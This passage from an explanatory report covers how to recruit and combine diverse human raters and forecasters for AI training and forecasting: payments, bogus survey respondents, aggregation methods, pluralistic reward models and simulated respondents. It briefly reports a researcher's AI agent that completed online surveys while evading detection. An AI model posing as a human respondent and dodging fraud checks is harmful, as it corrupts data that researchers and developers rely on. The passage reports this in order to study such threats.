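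The form of a payment can also affect who responds. In another experiment, NORC enclosed either one $2 bill or two $1 bills. The two bills produced a slightly higher response rate (7.9 percent compared with 7.2), but people who responded to the single bill were more likely to have no education beyond high school. Choosing the version with the higher response rate would therefore have brought in a smaller share of people with less education, a group most surveys underrepresent.

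### Diverse raters who see similar answers

AI developers can recruit a broad pool of raters and still learn little about how their preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, religious raters can only choose the one they dislike least, so their choices may look just like everyone else's.

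The researchers, most of them at Meta, first measured how much people disagree. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the adults of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for travel tips, and four possible replies to each. The researchers chose three of the replies to reflect different values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. People's choices varied widely within every country.

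The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading AI models and had GPT-4o classify the replies. In English, almost all the models favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. Their positions matched those of only 41 percent of the people surveyed.

Developers normally produce the answers for a comparison by running a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers produced in this way contained even one traditional answer. That is what one would expect if each answer independently had a 4 percent chance of being traditional:

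1 − 0.96⁴ = 15 percent

Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because a model can vary its wording without varying its values.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to ask one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with one that emphasised security rose from 30 to 53 percent.

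To test whether this helps a model learn, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and compared the original answers, which came from 21 models, with new answers that one Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always preferred a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained models on its choices and checked whether the trained models' answers expressed that value more strongly than the original model's did. Models trained on the original PRISM answers won only slightly more than half of these comparisons, while those trained on the answers written together won about 70 to 90 percent.

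The simulated rater had perfectly clear preferences, so the similarity of PRISM's answers was enough to stop the models from learning, even without careless or inconsistent raters. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human raters, who disagree about many things at once. GPT-4o also judged the finished models, and it had misclassified 14 to 22 percent of a set of test comparisons.

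### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, raters chose among three answers written together and one ordinary Llama answer. Each PRISM prompt has only one rater, but at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

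The raters came from a data-labelling platform, so people who don't use such platforms are still missing. The platform paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The researchers also selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but these include only 2,215 of the raters and leave out 39 percent of the people they had recruited.

The choice of answers also gives the researchers some influence over the result. If they ask a model for answers with "diverse values", raters can choose only among the values that appear in its answers. These answers are still better than four nearly identical ones.

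### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also ask people to write principles for a model instead of rating its answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the country on age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed short rules on the website Polis and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the rules with broad support into a set of principles, which Sana and colleagues later used to compare their models.

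Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles its staff had written. The models were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. This doesn't show that the choice of participants caused the difference, because the two sets of principles also differed in wording and emphasis. A model trained on the principles of a second panel, recruited in another way, would have been a better comparison.

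The project left out people in other countries, and the organisers screened participants for some familiarity with AI. The screening probably made the proposals more relevant, but it also excluded people who are affected by AI without knowing much about it.

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants, and revised some passages where the two differed. This is a more modest result than changing the model, since the model's answers may not reflect every revision even after training.

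### False answers for money

Recruiting missing groups through an opt-in panel can fail because some members give false answers to finish surveys quickly and collect the reward. They often claim to belong to groups that researchers are short of, so quotas and weights make the problem worse. In a 2022 experiment, 24 percent of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic also said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2 percent of the others.

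Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* investigated a widely reported opt-in poll from December 2023, in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question, in the same words, to its randomly recruited panel, and only 3 percent of people under 30 agreed. If false respondents always agreed and the genuine ones answered like Pew's panel, about 17.5 percent of the poll's supposed young adults would have to be false:

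17.5 + 0.825 × 3 = 20 percent

In 2023, Pew Research Center compared opt-in samples with official figures and found that the average errors were nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for adults overall. An AI developer who offers extra places or higher pay to raters from a scarce group gives people more reason to pretend they belong to it. If they do, the dataset would look balanced but still contain few people from that group.

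Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways to remove false respondents from an opt-in sample of 11,114 people. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10 percent claimed to have done. The second used a commercial screening service that checked people's answers and devices at the start. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national database of voters. The last column of the table shows how many of the remaining respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which few honest people would do.

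| Method | Respondents removed | Said yes to 10 or more questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Screening service | 48% | 2% |
| Match with voter database | 64% | 12% |

Matching made the problem worse because many honest people refused to give their names. Of those who refused, 3 percent said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed to give their names. Asking raters to prove who they are could similarly drive away people who care about privacy while keeping some who would supply someone else's details.

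All three methods also slightly increased the poll's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. False respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had partly offset the sample's Democratic lean, so removing them made that lean more visible in the results.

### Answers written by AI

People can now have a language model fill in a survey, so a sensible answer may not come from a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that in 2025 Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completed surveys and avoided detection. The abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) calls the threat to online survey research "potentially existential".

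Westwood showed that such fraud is possible but not that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the case and confuses several distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, also by authors from Prolific, that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. An outside specialist called that analysis rigorous but thought coordinated human fraud was a broader problem. The researcher Leib Litman had earlier found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for money.

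Even occasional chatbot use by raters matters to AI developers, because preference data are supposed to record what people want. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits the chatbot's choice under their own demographic profile. If many raters did this, demographic groups would look more alike than they are. Consistency checks might not catch it, since a chatbot may well be more consistent than a tired person.

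Recruiting people at random by post makes large-scale fraud harder. Pew picks addresses from a national database and writes to the people who live there, so nobody can open several accounts to collect more rewards, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). A genuine panellist could still use a chatbot to answer the questions.

### When is a small random sample better?

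A very large opt-in pool has almost no random error, so its total error is roughly its bias. A random sample has no bias if everyone responds, but it has random error. For a question on which opinion is evenly split, the two are equally accurate when

size of random sample = 0.25 / bias²

| Bias of the large pool | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 people |
| 2 points | 625 people |
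| 4 points | 156 people |
| 6 points | 69 people |
| 10 points | 25 people |

Pew's opt-in panels were still off by about six percentage points after the best weighting, so a perfect random sample of 100 people would have been more accurate on a typical question than any number of panellists.

Real random samples also lose people to nonresponse. If this gives the random sample a bias of 5 points and the large pool has a bias of 6, the random sample needs about 230 people to be more accurate. If both have a bias of 6 points, the larger pool is always at least as accurate, and it is probably cheaper.

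A few hundred randomly chosen people can't supply the tens of thousands of comparisons that developers use to train a reward model, but they could reveal a large bias in the main pool of raters. If 400 of them judged a few dozen pairs that the main pool had already judged, the margin of error for each pair would be about 5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, the sample would include only about 20 members and the margin would be about 22 points, so the developer would still have to recruit more members directly.

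## Can better aggregation or simulated people replace missing participants?

Recruitment is slow and expensive, and some people will never take part. Organisers can instead improve how they combine the answers they have, or ask a language model to answer on behalf of the missing people.

### Weighting forecasters by past accuracy

A plain average gives careful and careless forecasters the same influence. If organisers have scored people on earlier questions, they can give more weight to those who did well. Suppose one forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.1 and another has 0.3. Weights inversely proportional to these scores give the better forecaster 75 percent of the influence. If that forecaster now puts the chance of an event at 80 percent and the other says 40 percent, the combined forecast is 70 percent instead of 60.

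The evidence for this method comes mostly from geopolitics. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade on a prediction market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Across 261 events, the market was more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once analysts gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result.

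Organisers can also keep only the best forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared small crowds drawn from the top 2 percent of forecasters with crowds about three times as large drawn from other forecasters. The small crowds were more accurate, both when they traded in prediction markets and when they stated probabilities.

Some of the improvement from these methods comes from newer information. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, the average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.331, and the average of the most recent 30 percent scored 0.276. The full algorithm scored 0.245, so almost two-thirds of the improvement came from leaving out old forecasts.

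An accurate forecaster who repeats what everyone else thinks adds little to a crowd. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen therefore weight people by how much the crowd's accuracy falls without them, and leave out anyone who lowers it.

A good forecasting record in one subject may not carry over to another. The XPT's superforecasters had mostly earned their title on geopolitical questions, and they were more surprised by AI progress than the experts were. Also, nobody has a record on questions that take thirty years to resolve.

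### Extremizing

Averaging also wastes information when people hold separate pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, 2/3 is also right for the pair. If they saw different tosses, the pair has seen two heads, and the chance should be 3/4. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases.

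Extremizing moves the average away from 50 percent to make up for this. Analysts convert probabilities to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and raise the average odds to a power d:

extremized odds = (average odds)^d

A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, and 3/4 means odds of 3. If the experts saw different tosses, d should therefore be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58. If they saw the same toss, d should be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

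Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested this on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

| How the forecasts were combined | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average odds, all forecasts equal | 0.130 |
| Average odds, recent forecasts count more | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized with d = 1.55 | 0.111 |
| The same, moved away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.106 |

Extremizing helped, though less than favouring recent forecasts did. Sevilla chose a factor of 1.55 because it worked best on these same questions, which makes the method look better than it would on new ones. But a factor derived from theory, which approaches 1.73 for large crowds, did equally well without this tuning. The last row uses the share of questions that resolved "yes", 36 percent, which nobody could have known exactly in advance.

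*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model, extremizing a forecast slightly, or moving it a little further from 50 percent, is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. Extremizing can still do harm when the crowd's forecast is on the wrong side of 50 percent. For example, the XPT's experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold, which it later did. Extremizing with a factor of 1.73 would have lowered their forecast to 1.6 percent.

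### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority knows the answer and the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate it with a geography question. Reno, in Nevada, is west of Los Angeles, but most people assume the opposite. Suppose 30 percent of a crowd knows the answer and realises that few others do, predicting on average that 15 percent will say "west". The other 70 percent say "east" and expect only 10 percent to disagree with them. The average prediction for "west" is

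0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 percent

The actual share is 30 percent, so "west" is surprisingly popular and wins, although it would lose a vote by 70 to 30.

The method works because people who know an uncommon fact usually also know the common mistake, while people who make the mistake often don't realise there is another view. Confidence is a poorer guide, since people who are wrong can be just as sure of themselves.

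Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48 percent fewer on state capitals and 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. The artworks are the closest parallel to forecasts of AI breakthroughs. Everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare, so most people guess low, and a majority vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. When a work was priced at $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10 percent of the time.

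Results for future events are weaker. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the three studies by Rutchick and colleagues. FiveThirtyEight was a website that made forecasts with statistical models.

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| American football, best fifth on a quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
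| 2018 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 2018 US elections, high scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method did slightly better than voting among knowledgeable people, but the gains amount to a few games or races and could be due to chance. An earlier football study by Lee and colleagues found that the method did worse than voting even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) point out in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* that the method works only when information is spread through a crowd in a narrow set of ways, and they propose a more general procedure.

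### What can't aggregation recover?

Of these methods, the surprisingly popular answer is best suited to knowledge that only a few participants hold, but it can fail when very few hold it. If one person in 100 knows the answer and the rest expect 5 percent to disagree with them, the correct answer gets 1 percent of the votes, less than the predicted share of about 5 percent, so the method rejects it. Accuracy weighting can give that person more influence, but only if they also did well on earlier questions. Extremizing usually makes things worse here, because it exaggerates an average that the uninformed majority dominates. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which uses a lopsided distribution of forecasts as a sign of an informed minority and doesn't require people to predict one another's answers.

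None of these methods can recover a fact that nobody in the pool has any evidence about. Suppose an AI company has secretly solved a hard benchmark, and 100 forecasters have no hint of it. Their forecasts, their predictions about one another, and their past scores would all be the same if the company had failed. Every method uses only these numbers, so it would give the same probability, say 20 percent, in either case.

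A crowd can reach a conclusion that none of its members reached alone, as with the two coin tosses, but only if someone in the pool has seen each toss. The XPT participant who knew GPT-4's result left the question blank, so no aggregation formula could use that knowledge.

### Juries and separate reward models

Preferences have no correct answer to recover, but better aggregation can keep a large group from drowning out a smaller one, a problem that arises when one reward model pools everyone's choices.

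*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose whose judgement counts. It trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a comment, using the comment and the rater's identity and traits. A developer specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median verdict. The juries that online moderators chose changed 14 percent of the classifications.

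Jury learning requires a dataset that records who gave each rating and what traits they have, with several ratings from each person. If the dataset has no raters over 65, the developer can't put any on the jury. A model might predict their ratings from their age, but Orlikowski and colleagues found that traits barely help predict the ratings of people whose other ratings are unknown.

Another approach is to fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and combine the scores afterwards. Suppose group A is 80 percent of the population and group B is 20 percent, and their reward models give these scores to three possible answers:

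| | Group A | Group B | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Answer 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |

A developer who maximises the weighted average chooses answer 1, which group B dislikes, while one who cares most about the worst-off group chooses answer 2, which has the highest minimum score.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turned this second choice into a training method in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Its objective is to

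maximise the lowest of (average reward for group 1, average reward for group 2, …) − penalty

where the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The method doesn't need group labels. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, alternating between guessing which group each rater belongs to and refitting each group's reward model. Compared with ordinary training, it raised win rates by more than 16 percent on average and by more than 33 percent for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. But the researchers had created the groups for the experiment, giving them clearly different preferences, such as one for positive reviews and one for short ones. Real groups overlap much more.

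In the example, a third group missing from the pool might score the three answers 5, 1 and 7. Answer 2 would then have the lowest minimum score and the method should choose answer 3, but without that group's data it will still choose answer 2. The same problem arises if a group is defined too broadly. Group B's score of 6 for answer 2 could be the average of people who would give it 10 and people who would give it 2, and the method can't protect the dissatisfied half.

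MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare how satisfied different groups are, which preference data don't measure. A reward model predicts choices from the gaps between scores, so subtracting 9 from all of group A's scores leaves every prediction unchanged. But group A then appears badly off, and the method switches to group A's favourite, answer 1. Developers must therefore decide how to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which is partly a judgement about fairness.

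In the DeepMind paper *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how individuals would rate statements on political and moral questions, then used it to pick statements that a whole group would accept. When they secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the chosen statements.

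### Language models as survey respondents

A model could instead answer for the absent group. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real respondents to an academic election survey, including race, age, party and ideology, and had the model complete a sentence about how each person voted. For the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, the correlation between the model's answers and the real votes was at least 0.9.

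This result is impressive, but party and ideology predict votes so well that a simple statistical model would also have done well. The match was much weaker for people who leaned towards neither party.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested a harder task. They asked ChatGPT to play respondents from the same survey and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the links between people's traits and their ratings often differed from those in the survey. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later.

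The lack of variation makes simulated surveys look more precise than they are. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the calculated margin of error is half as large as it should be. An analyst can also cheaply generate a million answers, which leads to an extreme case of the Big Data Paradox.

Describing people in more detail has helped less than one might expect. In 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of members of a US panel from their answers to many earlier questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The extra detail didn't substantially improve estimates of the population's average answer. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, many of whom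 are already easy to recruit.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with people's on 20 datasets. The best model scored about 41 out of 100, and models were especially poor at simulating specific demographic groups. Training models to follow instructions made them better at simulating answers to questions on which people mostly agree, but worse on questions that divide people.

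Common ways of training and testing the models may be part of the problem. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, point out that a person might answer the same question differently on another day. Suppose someone would choose option A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent. A model that reproduces these probabilities exactly and a model that always chooses A would get the same mark on most tests, because those tests check only whether a model's most likely answer matches the one recorded answer. Training on single recorded answers also pushes models towards always choosing one option.

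Wang and colleagues propose training models on the mix of answers that similar people gave to similar questions. To test this, they asked 193 people to show how likely they were to choose each answer to 100 questions by dividing a set of balls among the options. The method reduced the gap between the model's probabilities and people's by 31 percent on one standard measure. But people's estimates of how they might answer may not match how they would behave. For a group missing from the data, the method would also have to borrow answers from the most similar people outside that group.

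This difficulty applies to all simulated respondents. Researchers can check simulated answers only for groups that have given real ones. A developer with no raters from rural Indonesia can generate thousands of answers for people there, but can't find out whether the answers are right without asking some of them.

### AI forecasters as members of a crowd

Simulated forecasters are easier to check, and they have become very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranks above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Matching superforecasters on this benchmark was still a departure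 from earlier results in November 2025, when *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that did so.

The superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this objection, though the company has an interest in the superforecasters doing well.

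A Metaculus tournament avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, a difference well within chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, remain an open challenge.

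A crowd benefits from an accurate new member most if that member makes different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, to forecast 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. By the formula for correlated errors, three such models are worth

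3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent forecasters

and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1.3.

But 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' forecasts are. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so a surprising outcome adds to everyone's error. If two people predicted coin tosses by each saying 40 or 60 percent at random, their forecasts would be unrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 because both include the same unpredictable toss. A fair comparison would calculate the correlation for people and models on the same questions.

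There is less evidence on whether AI systems share people's mistakes. Spiro found that the models' average bias in each subject correlated at 0.87 with that of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release, but this was based on only five subjects, and the correlation disappeared in the later period, which had 60 questions. Spiro also found no clear sign that ChatGPT had moved human forecasts closer to the models' forecasts, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

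On ForecastBench, AI systems can use the human crowd's opinion because the market questions include the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. A system that stays close to the price will be accurate but will add little to the crowd's forecast.

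Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models without internet access. On 94 questions resolved after the models' training data ended, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. A formula with model weights fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and the weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy. With only 15 models, this pattern could be due to chance. Without recent news, the models were also much less accurate than human traders had been when each model's training data ended.

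Adding more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals. Choosing bots by their track records works much as it does with people.

A mixed group can do better if people and machines err independently. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a simple rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine decide separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time and the machine 80 percent, with independent errors. They agree on the right answer 56 percent of the time and disagree 38 percent of the time, so the group is right

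0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 83 percent

of the time. If the machine has learned people's mistakes, they will agree on wrong answers more often and the gain will shrink or disappear.

### Combining a few people with many simulations

Defenders of simulated respondents propose more modest uses than replacing people, such as testing a questionnaire before paying anyone to answer it. A simulated pilot might have shown that some LEAP respondents would misread the question about what share of panellists would choose each scenario. But models react to wording differently from people, so a pilot can show that a question is confusing but not how much it would distort people's answers.

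Another use is to correct simulated answers with a small human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the statistics for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average of many simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a model simulates the whole target population, and 62 percent of the simulated people prefer answer A. The organisers also ask 200 real people. The model predicted that 58 percent of those 200 would prefer A, but only 50 percent do. The model's prediction was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 62 − 8 = 54 percent.

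How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated answers. With plenty of simulated answers, weighted optimally, n people provide as much information as about n / (1 − ρ²) people would without them. If ρ is 0.7, the 200 people are equivalent to 392. At the digital twins' average of 0.2, they are equivalent to only 208, so recruiting eight more people would help as much.

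The correction is also only as representative as the human sample. Suppose the 200 people all come from the half of the population that joins online panels, and the model overstates support for A by 8 points in that half but by 20 points in the other half. The average overstatement is 14 points, so the true figure is 48 percent and the corrected estimate is still 6 points too high. To remove the remaining error, the organisers would have to recruit people from the missing half.
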